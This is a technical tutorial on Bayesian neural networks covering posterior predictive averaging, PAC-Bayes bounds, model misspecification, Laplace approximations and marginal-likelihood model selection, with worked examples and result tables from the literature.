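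Averaging multiplies the logit by a factor k between 0 and 1. With a mean logit of 3 and a variance of 9, k is 0.47, so the logit falls to 1.41 and the probability falls from 0.95 to about 0.80 (numerical integration gives 0.81). The loss falls from 3.05 to 1.63 if the prediction is wrong and rises from 0.05 to 0.22 if it is right. Averaging therefore lowers the expected loss here if the classifier is wrong more than about 11% of the time.

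The factor depends on the input. With the same mean logit and a variance of 1, the probability would fall only to 0.93. Moderation therefore lowers confidence most where the posterior is least certain, unlike dividing all the logits by one constant.

Since k is positive, the moderated logit keeps its sign, so the predicted class doesn't change. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves this for two-class networks with a Gaussian distribution over all the weights, using a linear approximation of the network around the mean. If that mean is the MAP estimate, averaging under this approximation leaves the original network's accuracy unchanged.

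### How averaging can change the class

A real network isn't linear in its weights, so the average logit can differ from the logit at the MAP weights and can even have the opposite sign. The posterior can also have several peaks. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) expresses the predictive distribution of a two-class network as a weighted sum of moderated terms, one for each component of the posterior. The highest peak need not have the largest weight, because a tall, narrow peak can contain less probability than a low, broad one. Suppose the component around the MAP estimate has 30% of the posterior and gives class 1 a probability of 0.80, while a second component has the other 70% and gives class 1 a probability of 0.30. The average is 0.45, so averaging changes the prediction from class 1 to class 2.

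With three classes, the average can favour a class that no single network would. If one network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, their average is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The second class has the highest probability in the average, but not in either network.

These changes are not necessarily improvements. The main reason to expect them to help on average is a theorem that assumes the Bayesian model is true.

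### Why the posterior predictive is optimal under its own model

Suppose the true weights w are drawn at random from the prior, and the training labels and a new label y at input x all follow the likelihood p(y | x, w). Let q(y | x, D) be any rule that turns the training data D and the new input x into a probability distribution over labels. Then no q has a lower expected log loss than the posterior predictive p(y | x, D).

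To prove it, hold the training data and the new input fixed. By Bayes' rule, the true weights given the data have the distribution p(w | D). The new label therefore has the distribution

∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw = p(y | x, D)

In this setting, then, the posterior predictive is the actual distribution of the new label given everything the predictor has seen. The extra loss from using q instead is

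E[ −log q(y | x, D) ] − E[ −log p(y | x, D) ] = E[ KL( p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D) ) ] ≥ 0

where the last expectation is over training sets and new inputs. KL divergence is never negative, which completes the proof. Equality requires q to match the posterior predictive with probability 1. *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss* credits the general result to the statistician John Aitchison, and *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) cites him for the special case that plugging in a single estimate of the parameters does worse.

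In the regression example, the posterior predictive variance at x = 4 is 5, so the MAP model has an expected loss of 3.42 and the posterior average has 2.22. The difference of 1.20 is the KL divergence between the two Gaussians. The same argument applies to accuracy. Since the posterior predictive is the true distribution of the label, choosing its most probable class minimises the expected number of errors.

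The theorem has strong assumptions:

- The true weights come from the same prior that the predictor uses. In particular, some setting of the weights reproduces the true label distribution exactly.
- Given the weights and the inputs, the labels are independent and follow the likelihood. The inputs themselves carry no information about the weights.
- The predictor computes the average exactly.
- The loss is an expectation over all the weights and training sets that the model could generate.

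The last condition means that another predictor can do better on a particular data set, as the MAP model did when the label was 6. The first condition almost certainly fails for photographs or text, because a Gaussian prior with a convenient variance doesn't describe how image labels arise. The theorem does apply to artificial labels drawn from the network's own prior.

### Good on average, poor in the worst case

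A method that is optimal on average over the prior can still perform badly for weights that are unlikely under the prior. Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied the worst case in a very simple problem. The task is to estimate an unknown vector θ of p numbers from an observed vector Y, which equals θ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The prior for θ is the distribution of a ReLU network's output at one fixed input when the weights are Gaussian with fixed variances.

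The risk of an estimator is its expected squared error for a given θ. Estimating θ by Y itself has risk p for every θ, and no estimator has a lower maximum risk. An estimator is minimax if its maximum risk is also p. The Bayesian estimate with the network prior shrinks Y towards zero, which reduces the risk when θ is small. Coulson and Wells proved that for large θ the risk rises above p, so the estimate is not minimax.

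The cause is the tail of the prior. Under a network with d layers, the density of Y at a distance r from zero falls at least as fast as exp(−κr^(2/d)) for some positive constant κ. The prior makes large values so improbable that the estimator keeps shrinking them too much. Adding layers makes the tails heavier, which moves the problem to larger θ but never removes it. Changing the width affects only constants.

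They fixed this by giving the overall output variance its own heavy-tailed prior, a beta-prime distribution with parameters 1 and p/2 − 2, which requires p ≥ 5. The resulting estimate is minimax. For p = 5, it shrinks an observation whose squared length is 5, a typical value for pure noise, to about 36% of its original size, and one whose squared length is 100 to 94%.

In simulations with a three-layer network, the fixed-variance prior's risk clearly exceeded the minimax risk for p = 5, but by much less for p = 50 and p = 100. The horseshoe prior did worse when no entry of θ was near zero, with its risk rising to about 7.5 for p = 5 and 130 for p = 100.

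Coulson and Wells extended the result to predicting a whole distribution under KL loss. The beta-prime version is minimax there too. It is also admissible, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well for every θ and better for some. The proof of admissibility reuses Aitchison's theorem that only the posterior predictive minimises average loss over the prior. A predictor that was never worse would also attain that minimum, so it must be the posterior predictive. The same argument works for other proper priors with positive density, so admissibility gives little reason to prefer any particular one.

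The theory uses the exact posterior, so the excess risk comes from the prior. However, the network is evaluated at one fixed input and never has to generalise to other inputs, so it's unclear how much the result matters for ordinary supervised learning.

### The Jensen gap

One guarantee for averaging needs no assumption about the prior or the data. Because −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

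−log( average of p(y | x, w) ) ≤ average of ( −log p(y | x, w) )

So the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average loss of the individual networks. This holds for any distribution over weights, including a poor approximation to the posterior.

Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the true label. Their log losses are 0.11 and 1.20, with an average of 0.65. The averaged probability is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.51, so averaging lowers the expected loss by 0.14 compared with picking one of the two networks at random. But the better network alone has a loss of 0.11.

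Averaging can beat the best single network over a whole test set if different networks do well on different examples. It can't beat the best network on any one example, because an average of probabilities can't exceed the largest of them. If one network gives the true labels of two examples probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.9, each network has a mean log loss of 0.65 and their average has a loss of 0.51. If the first network instead gives 0.9 on both examples and the second gives 0.3 on both, the average still has a loss of 0.51, but the first network has a loss of only 0.11.

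Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, derived a lower bound on the gain. For classification, where probabilities are at most 1, the bound implies that averaging reduces the expected loss by at least half the variance, across networks, of the probability given to the true label. In the example the variance is 0.09, so the guaranteed gain is 0.045, about a third of the actual gain. If the networks all agree, the gain is zero, which is the usual explanation for why deep ensembles need diverse members.

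Neither inequality depends on Bayes' rule, so when an averaged prediction beats its typical member, we learn little about whether the weights came from anything like the true posterior.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives guarantees about test performance without assuming that the model is true. It does assume that the N training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the test data. Let P be a distribution over weights chosen without looking at those examples, and let Q be any other distribution, which may depend on them. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

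average test loss ≤ average training loss + √( (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

for every Q at once, where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, credit this form to David McAllester, with a later tightening by Andreas Maurer.

For N = 50,000, a KL divergence of 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.22. If networks drawn from Q have an average training error of 3%, the theorem bounds their average test error at about 25%. Reducing the square root to 0.05 would require a KL divergence of about 240, which is very little for a network with millions of weights.

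The bound favours distributions rather than single solutions. The KL divergence from a continuous prior to a single weight vector is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a MAP estimate. The divergence is smaller for a distribution Q that stays spread out, and a weight adds nothing to it if it stays independent of the others and keeps its prior distribution. But the divergence can become very large when Q specifies the weights precisely. Suppose Q treats a million weights as independent Gaussians, each with the prior mean and a hundredth of the prior standard deviation. Each weight contributes about 4.1 to the KL divergence, and with 50,000 examples the added term exceeds 6. Such a bound is called vacuous, because the loss is at most 1 anyway.

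Another limitation is that the theorem bounds the average loss of randomly drawn networks, not the loss of their averaged prediction. For log loss, Jensen's inequality makes the bound valid for the averaged prediction too. For classification errors, the standard conversion doubles the bound. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) note in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* that a majority vote makes at most twice as many errors as a randomly drawn member. A bound of 25% for the random network therefore becomes 50% for the vote.

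### Bayes' rule as the minimiser of a bound

Germain and colleagues' main result concerns a related bound for log loss, in which the quantity to minimise is

N · (average training NLL under Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

If P is the prior, one can rewrite this as

KL( Q ‖ p(w | D) ) − log p(D)

The second term doesn't depend on Q, and the first is zero only when Q is the posterior. The posterior therefore minimises the bound, and the minimum is minus the log evidence. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that the log evidence and McAllester's bound combine the same two quantities, training fit and KL divergence. The log evidence penalises the divergence directly, while the bound puts it inside a square root.

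This justifies the posterior without requiring anyone to believe the prior, but the justification is weaker than it looks because the theorem needs a bounded log loss. Log loss is unbounded unless one excludes weights that give very small probabilities. Germain and colleagues extended the theorem to some unbounded losses by making further assumptions about the data.

More seriously, the version of the bound that Bayes' rule minimises contains a constant that doesn't shrink with more data. If the loss ranges from a to b, the constant is (b − a)²/2. For a range of 2, the constant is also 2, so the bound is always vacuous. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same lack of convergence. A different setting makes the bound converge, but the distribution that minimises it divides the log-likelihood by √N, which is about 224 for 50,000 examples. That distribution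 is far more spread out than the posterior. The theory therefore supports a compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior, but it doesn't show that Bayes' rule gives the right balance.

### The tightest recent certificates

For a long time, bounds of this kind were vacuous for neural networks. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed non-vacuous bounds for stochastic networks with many more weights than training examples, which made PAC-Bayes popular in deep learning. The best bounds are now much tighter, mostly because they no longer include a complexity penalty for every weight.

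Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, stay closest to the original approach. They write each m × n weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices of rank r and put distributions on these factors. The complexity term then grows like √(r(m + n)) instead of √(mn). For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and rank 15, the square root falls from 1,000 to about 173.

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) replaces distributions over weights with distributions over data-generating processes, so its generalization bound does not depend on the number of weights. On MNIST, for networks with up to 4.2 million weights, its error bounds were between 8.8% and 10.3%. The convolutional networks had actual test errors of about 1%.

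The lowest figures come from a method that has no KL term. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) certify an ordinary trained network through its last hidden layer. They retrain the network with part of the data held out and classify the held-out examples by the labels of their nearest neighbours in that layer. The certificate is the sum of upper limits on the nearest-neighbour classifier's errors, its disagreements with the retrained network, and the retrained network's disagreements with the final one.

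| Method and data | Certified error |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet-process PAC-Bayes, MNIST | 8.8–10.3% |
| Göring and colleagues, MNIST | 2.6% |
| Göring and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 12.4% |
| Göring and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 44.6% |
| Göring and colleagues, CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 1.4% |
| Göring and colleagues, ImageNet, pretrained features | 23.1% |

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last two rows are certificates for a nearest-neighbour classifier built on features from DINOv2, a large image network trained on other data. With fixed features, the method is essentially to measure the error on labelled held-out examples and add a statistical margin. On CIFAR-10 the measured error was 0.9% and the certificate was 1.4%. Such a certificate is useful, but it explains less about why the network generalises than a bound computed from the training data would.

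Bazinet and colleagues find a simpler surrogate model that has a good bound, then add an upper limit on how often the surrogate and the real network disagree, estimated on unlabelled data. The surrogate can come from PAC-Bayes, and the real network needs no modification. They applied the method to networks as large as the language model GPT-2. The distribution over weights is used only to prove a bound for a conventional network, so a tight bound is no evidence that averaging would improve the network's predictions.

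### When the model is wrong

If no setting of the weights reproduces the true label distribution, the model is misspecified and the optimality theorem no longer applies. The two main criticisms of Bayes' rule in this case lead to different conclusions.

Peter Grünwald is concerned that the posterior may fail to concentrate on the best available weights, even with a lot of data. He and Thijs van Ommen gave examples of this in misspecified linear models. Grünwald's Safe Bayesian method uses the data to choose a power below 1 and raises the likelihood to it, so that each observation changes the posterior less and the posterior does concentrate on the best available weights.

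Masegosa argues that concentrating on the best single setting of the weights can itself make predictions worse. Bayes' rule minimises a bound on the average loss of individual networks, but prediction depends on the loss of their average, which Jensen's inequality shows is no larger. The average loss is linear in the distribution over weights, so putting all the probability on the best setting minimises it, and the posterior approaches that solution with enough data. No mixture can beat the best setting if the model is correct, but if it's wrong, a mixture of settings that disagree may predict better than any of them.

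A model of coin flips shows how this happens. Suppose the labels are flips of a fair coin and the model has only two settings, which give heads a probability of 0.8 and 0.2. An equal mixture of the two is exactly right and has an expected loss of 0.69, compared with 0.92 for either setting alone. After 100 flips with 55 heads, an unremarkable result, the data favour the first setting by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The posterior predictive probability of heads is then almost 0.8. More flips usually make the posterior more lopsided.

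To remedy this, Masegosa subtracts a term for the variance between networks from the training objective, so that training rewards disagreement. He tested the new objective on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with networks of 20 hidden units. It generally gave a lower test NLL than standard variational inference, and a tighter version did better still. The exception was CIFAR-10 classification, where none of the variational methods beat the MAP estimate. Ensembles trained with the variance term did best. Their members started from identical weights and were trained on the same batches of data, so only that term could make them differ.

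This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of misspecification, because the variational methods treated every weight as independent. The extra term could have been compensating for a poor approximation rather than a flaw in the exact posterior. *PACᵐ-Bayes* (2020) makes the same theoretical distinction and trains on the loss of the averaged predictions of several sampled networks. It also reports that this gives better predictive distributions than scoring each sample separately.

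One reply is that misspecification limits what Bayes' rule can gain but doesn't make it much worse than the best single setting. In the coin example with equal prior probabilities, the evidence is at least half the likelihood of the better setting. Minus the log evidence is the total loss from predicting each flip from the earlier ones, so this loss exceeds the better setting's by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, over any number of flips. With continuous weights, the extra loss is larger and depends on the prior.

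Another reply, from *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019), uses PAC-Bayes to argue that averaging over models has a stronger guarantee than choosing the best one, without assuming that one of them is true. But these guarantees are only upper bounds on the loss, so the method with the lower bound can still have the higher loss.

Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, questions whether misspecification justifies changing Bayes' rule. He proves that misspecification makes a temperature below 1 helpful only if the posterior underfits, meaning that it could fit even the training data better. He also shows that a posterior at a temperature other than 1 is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior, so tuning the temperature can be seen as a way of choosing a better model.

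Masegosa's argument is also strongest when there are enough data for the posterior to collapse onto one setting of the weights. Large networks are usually far from that limit, since Kobialka and colleagues found that many weights in such networks keep nearly the same distribution as under the prior. Both criticisms imply that the posterior should have more spread than Bayes' rule gives, at least in the cases that motivated them. But the ResNets of Fortuin and colleagues improved at temperatures below 1, which reduce the spread. Misspecification may still contribute to that result, but neither argument predicts it.

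## Why the posterior is intractable, and the Laplace approximation

One can average over the posterior of the toy network f(x) = w₁ tanh(w₂x) by summing over a grid of weight values, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of weights. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25.6 million weights. A grid with just two values per weight would have 2^25,600,000 points, a number with about 7.7 million digits.

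*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* points out that a large network with weights drawn at random from the prior will practically never fit the data, so an average over any feasible number of draws is far too noisy to use.

A Gaussian posterior would make the integral easier, but its covariance matrix is too large to store for a network with 25.6 million weights. The matrix has (25.6 million)² ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take up 2.6 petabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take on the order of 10²² operations.

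The true posterior isn't Gaussian. Flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, and so does swapping two units in the same layer. A layer of ten tanh units therefore has 10! · 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent copies of each solution. These copies are harmless for prediction because they all compute the same function, so a method only needs to explore one of them. Peaks that correspond to different functions and the irregular shape of individual peaks are more serious problems. In *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks*, Javid, Handley and colleagues (2020) sampled the whole posterior of a small network with 45 unknowns and found several peaks with curved, clearly non-Gaussian correlations.

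### A Gaussian from the curvature at the MAP estimate

The Laplace approximation ignores all but one peak and replaces that peak with a Gaussian. Let

M(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

which is the summed loss plus the prior's penalty. Its gradient is zero at the MAP estimate, so the second-order expansion around that point has no linear term:

M(w) ≈ M(w_MAP) + ½ (w − w_MAP)ᵀ H (w − w_MAP)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M at the MAP estimate. The posterior is proportional to exp(−M(w)), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so

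p(w | D) ≈ N(w_MAP, H⁻¹)

The Laplace approximation gives a small variance to weights whose small changes sharply raise the loss, and nearly the prior variance to weights that hardly affect it. It starts from an ordinary trained network, so one can apply it to a network that somebody else trained. Software libraries such as *laplax* (2025) automate most of the work.

For the toy network, the Laplace approximation gives standard deviations of 0.37 for w₁ and 0.49 for w₂. Their correlation is −0.97 because a steeper curve needs a smaller height to pass through the data. The standard deviation of the output is 0.07 at x = 1 and 0.35 at x = 3, compared with exact values of 0.07 and 0.30. The Gaussian is therefore quite good here, even though it covers only one of the two peaks.

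### Making the curvature affordable

With a Gaussian prior of variance σ², the prior's part of the Hessian is simply 1/σ² on the diagonal. The likelihood's part is harder. Each training example contributes one term with the first derivatives of the network's outputs and another with their second derivatives. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first:

G = Σ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ)

Here J(xₙ) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and Λₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. For a two-class network that gives class 1 a probability of p, Λₙ is p(1 − p), so an example at p = 0.5 contributes about 25 times as much curvature as one at p = 0.99 with the same derivatives. G never has negative eigenvalues, so adding the prior's term always gives a valid precision matrix for the Gaussian.

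Dropping the second derivatives does change the answer. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, showed that it amounts to replacing the network with a linear function of its weights:

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w_MAP) + J(x)(w − w_MAP)

The function is still nonlinear in the input x. In the toy network, the weights that fit the data lie on a curve, which the linear version replaces with a straight line. This makes the approximate posterior too wide.

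G has as many entries as the covariance matrix, so large networks need further shortcuts. The simplest is to keep only the diagonal, which for ResNet-50 is 25.6 million numbers. This ignores all correlations between weights. The table shows the effect on the toy network. The standard deviations are for the linearised output. The last column gives the share of weight vectors drawn from each distribution for which the original network slopes downwards, although the data slope upwards.

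| Posterior for the toy network | Output SD at x = 1 | Output SD at x = 3 | Draws with the wrong slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Laplace, full Hessian | 0.07 | 0.35 | 2% |
| Laplace, Gauss–Newton | 0.07 | 0.57 | 12% |
| Laplace, diagonal of the Hessian | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0% |

The diagonal version is too uncertain at the training inputs and far too confident away from them.

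Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) treats different layers as independent but keeps correlations between weights within each layer, in a compressed form. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has 10¹² entries. KFAC instead stores two matrices of 10⁶ entries each, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The product of an entry from each approximates an entry of the full matrix, and would equal it if the inputs and gradients were independent. Inverting the two small matrices is enough to invert the approximation to the full matrix.

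A last-layer approximation saves even more by fixing the earlier layers at their trained values. With 512 features feeding ten classes, the last layer has 5,120 weights, and its full covariance has a manageable 26 million entries. The outputs are also linear in these weights, so the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the true Hessian. However, the method ignores uncertainty about the features.

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, compared three versions on a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, with three random seeds each.

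| Curvature matrix | Accuracy | NLL | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 89.4% | 0.302 | 29.5 s |
| KFAC | 89.9% | 0.282 | 30.6 s |
| Full Gauss–Newton | 89.8% | 0.285 | 62.8 s |

KFAC is about as good as the full matrix and takes half as long to make predictions. Daxberger and colleagues recommend KFAC on the last layer alone for networks that are already trained. Treating all the weights as uncertain usually made the predictions worse, because the averaged network underfitted.

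### Why the predictions should be linearised too

Averaging the original network's outputs over weights drawn from the Gaussian can fail badly, because some draws may land where the true posterior has almost no probability. In the toy network, 12% of draws from the Gauss–Newton version land in such a region and give a curve that slopes the wrong way.

Immer and colleagues argue that the Gaussian is a posterior for the linearised network, so the linearised network should also be used for prediction. Its output at any input is then Gaussian, with mean f(x, w_MAP) and variance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ, where Σ is the approximate covariance. For classification, one can apply MacKay's moderation formula to this Gaussian instead of drawing samples.

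They tested both methods on convolutional networks, using the same kind of KFAC posterior.

| Data and method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MAP | 91.4% | 0.258 | 0.017 |
| Fashion-MNIST, original network | 84.4% | 0.942 | 0.411 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linearised network | 92.3% | 0.244 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10, MAP | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 |
| CIFAR-10, original network | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 |
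| CIFAR-10, linearised network | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 |

On CIFAR-10, averaging the original network's predictions gives an NLL not much better than the 2.30 from guessing uniformly among ten classes. Using the linearised network instead recovers all the lost accuracy, so the failure comes from the approximation rather than from Bayesian averaging itself.

The improvement over the MAP network is much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the NLL falls by 0.004, well within the error bars, and calibration gets slightly worse. Immer and colleagues also tried an equivalent Gaussian process that keeps all the correlations between weights but uses only 3,200 training examples. It reduced the NLL to 0.555 and the ECE to 0.017, with an accuracy of 81.0%. The KFAC version therefore seems to miss much of the possible improvement in calibration.

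The linearised network with a full covariance had a lower NLL than the MAP network on three of eight small classification data sets and a higher NLL on the other five. Four of the five increases were about 0.01 or less, but on a set of handwritten digits the NLL rose from 0.094 to 0.250. Immer and colleagues chose the prior width separately for each method on validation data, so the small gains can't be attributed to averaging alone.

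An earlier remedy was to keep the original network and narrow the Gaussian. On CIFAR-10 this gave an accuracy of 80.8% and an NLL of 0.588, slightly better than the linearised network's. Narrowing the posterior is similar to lowering the temperature below 1.

The last-layer version is a safer choice. Daxberger and colleagues report that it kept the MAP network's accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared, and added almost no overhead. On images from other data sets, it lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 76% to 69%. But it hardly improved the use of confidence scores to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A random familiar image scored higher than a random unfamiliar one 92.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the MAP network.

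They also tested the last-layer version on five larger problems in which the test data came from new hospitals, countries or users. It was much better calibrated than the MAP network, but only about as well calibrated as dividing all the logits by one constant. They tuned the prior variance on validation data, so both methods had a single number to adjust for calibration. Most of the benefit may have come from that adjustment.

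### The evidence and the Occam factor

The same expansion gives an estimate of the evidence. If M includes the normalising constants of the prior and likelihood, the evidence is the integral of exp(−M(w)), and the Gaussian integral has a known value. For D weights,

log p(D) ≈ log p(D | w_MAP) + log p(w_MAP) + (D/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

where D on its own is the number of weights and p(D) is still the evidence. In the toy network this gives 0.19 for one peak. Doubling it to include the mirror image gives 0.38, very close to the exact 0.37. With the Gauss–Newton matrix, the total is 0.61.

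The first term measures fit and the other three form the Occam factor, which penalises complexity. For one weight with a prior standard deviation of σ and a posterior standard deviation of s, the log of the Occam factor is

log(s/σ) − w_MAP² / (2σ²)

If a weight's standard deviation shrinks from σ = 1 under the prior to s = 0.01 under the posterior, the log evidence falls by log 100, or 4.6 nats (units of natural logarithm). A weight that needs this much precision raises the evidence only if it improves the training log-likelihood by more than 4.6 nats. A weight that the data don't constrain doesn't lower the evidence, since s stays equal to σ. The evidence is therefore quite different from a penalty on the number of weights.

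The symmetric copies matter more for the evidence than for predictions. If the copies are well separated, the log evidence should include the log of their number, which is 22 for ten tanh units and 56 for twenty. An estimate from a single peak therefore underestimates the larger network's log evidence by 34 nats more than the smaller network's.

The same problem arises whenever the posterior has repeated peaks. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* gives an example in which the data depend on a weight w only through sin(w), and the prior for w is uniform between −a and a. If this range is already wide, doubling it halves the prior density but doubles the number of peaks, so the true evidence stays about the same, while the Laplace estimate falls by half because it includes only one peak.

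### How many weights the data determine

Let the prior precision be α = 1/σ², and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the likelihood's part of the Hessian. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the data determine one direction in weight space. MacKay's effective number of parameters is

γ = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

A direction adds almost 1 to this sum if the data determine it much more strongly than the prior does, and almost 0 if the prior determines it much more strongly. Suppose a network has five weights, the five directions have eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and α is 1. The terms are then 0.990, 0.909, 0.5, 0.091 and 0.010, so the network has 2.5 effective parameters.

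The effective number of parameters also gives a rule for choosing the prior width. The terms of the log evidence that depend directly on α are

(D/2) log α − α‖w_MAP‖²/2 − ½ Σ log(λᵢ + α)

Setting the derivative to zero gives α‖w_MAP‖² = γ, so MacKay's update is

α ← γ / ‖w_MAP‖²

If the five weights have a squared length of 10, the update lowers α from 1 to 0.25, which doubles the prior standard deviation. The weaker prior raises γ to about 3.1. One then retrains the network, recomputes the eigenvalues and repeats the update until α stops changing. The tutorial *Bayesian Neural Networks* explains that a similar rule estimates the variance of the label noise by dividing the sum of squared training errors by N − γ instead of N. This corrects for the part of the noise that the network's γ effective parameters have already fitted.

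Each layer can also have its own α, since the weights in different layers have different roles. In the toy network, w₂ depends on the units of the input and w₁ on the units of the output, so using the same prior width for both is rather arbitrary.

### Does the evidence predict test performance?

In MacKay's early networks, the evidence correlated with test error, at least when the model suited the problem. According to Javid and colleagues, he treated a poor correlation as a sign that the model needed improvement. In his example, using separate prior widths for different groups of weights improved the networks and restored the correlation.

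His evidence values were Laplace estimates, so it remained unclear whether the exact evidence would do as well. Javid and colleagues tested this with nested sampling, which starts with points drawn from the prior and repeatedly replaces the worst-fitting one with a better-fitting one. The method estimates the evidence from the rate at which the remaining prior volume shrinks, without assuming that the posterior is Gaussian. They compared 49 combinations of architecture, nonlinearity and prior on a set of 506 house prices, using half the data for training and averaging over ten random splits. Their largest model had 156 unknowns and took up to 12 hours.

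Models with higher evidence generally had lower test error. ReLU units did better than tanh units on both measures when the prior widths were fixed, and learned prior widths did better than fixed ones. Averaging models in proportion to their evidence lowered the mean squared error slightly, from 0.179 for the best single model to 0.173 for the best weighted average. These results come from one small data set, but they show that the correlation between evidence and test error isn't an artefact of the Laplace approximation.

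Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, applied MacKay's idea to much larger networks. They interrupt training every few epochs, compute the Laplace evidence with a curvature matrix that is quick to calculate, and adjust each layer's prior width to increase the evidence. In large experiments this roughly doubles the training time. The table compares the resulting CIFAR-10 networks with baselines that mostly use cross-validated priors.

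| Network on CIFAR-10 | Baseline accuracy and NLL | Evidence, KFAC | Evidence, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 77.4%, 0.680 | 80.5%, 0.644 | 80.2%, 0.600 |
| ResNet | 83.7%, 1.060 | 86.1%, 0.595 | 85.8%, 0.464 |

The diagonal version gave the lower NLL on both networks, although MacKay had dismissed diagonal approximations as "no good". A crude curvature matrix may be good enough for choosing a prior width even if it describes the posterior poorly. The baselines came from other papers or used their settings, so the comparison with them isn't fully controlled.

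On eight small regression data sets, Immer and colleagues tuned the prior this way and predicted with a single MAP network. It matched or beat Bayesian averages with cross-validated priors on six of them. In these cases the benefit came from choosing a better prior, without averaging. The one clear failure was in predicting the resistance of yacht hulls, where the version with the full Gauss–Newton matrix had a test NLL of 5.89, compared with 1.01 for a cross-validated Laplace approximation.

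They then ranked about 40 trained networks per data set by their evidence. The rank correlation with test accuracy was 97% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 69% on Fashion-MNIST, where a much smaller network often had higher evidence than a slightly more accurate one.

### When evidence and test performance disagree

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a similar set-up in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They compared 25 convolutional networks and ResNets at fixed prior precisions. At a precision of 100, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. As the precision fell to 0.1 and then 0.001, the correlation between evidence and accuracy became increasingly negative, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed.

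The two studies are compatible, because Immer and colleagues tuned the prior precision of every layer before comparing networks. When Lotfi and colleagues did the same, the correlation became positive again. When they tuned a single precision for the whole network, it remained negative among the convolutional networks. The 97% correlation therefore depends on the choice of prior, and there is no general rule for how many prior precisions to tune.

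A way to see the problem is to write the log evidence as a sum of predictions:

log p(D) = Σ log p(yₙ | xₙ, all earlier examples)

The later terms measure how well the model predicts after seeing most of the data, which is what matters for a test set, but the early terms, which measure how well it predicts from very little data, count just as much. Suppose we estimate the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 from 100 observations that happen to average zero. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 100 lowers the log evidence by 4.6 but barely changes the prediction for the next observation.

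Lotfi and colleagues give an example in which the worse model has the higher evidence. They generated noisy data from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then compared a nine-frequency model with a three-frequency one. The larger model predicted new points better once there were about 50 training examples, but the smaller model had the higher evidence until there were 297. The disagreement comes from the prior, which allowed the high frequencies to be as strong as the low ones. It can't be due to an approximation, because both models are linear in their parameters. A prior with the correct amplitudes gave good predictions at every data set size.

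Maximising the evidence can also cause overfitting. If the prior has enough adjustable settings, one can centre it tightly on weights that fit the training noise, and the evidence will be high because that prior predicts the training data almost perfectly. The Occam factor doesn't prevent this, since the posterior barely differs from such a prior. Tuning one precision per layer is fairly safe because a ResNet has only a few hundred of them, but this argument doesn't justify tuning the prior mean of every weight.

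As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving out the early terms. Their conditional evidence is the probability of the later part of the training data given the earlier part. It correlated positively with test accuracy at every prior precision they tried, though the largest convolutional networks were outliers because they were overconfident. It is much closer to validation on held-out data than the full evidence is, so it loses part of what made the evidence attractive.

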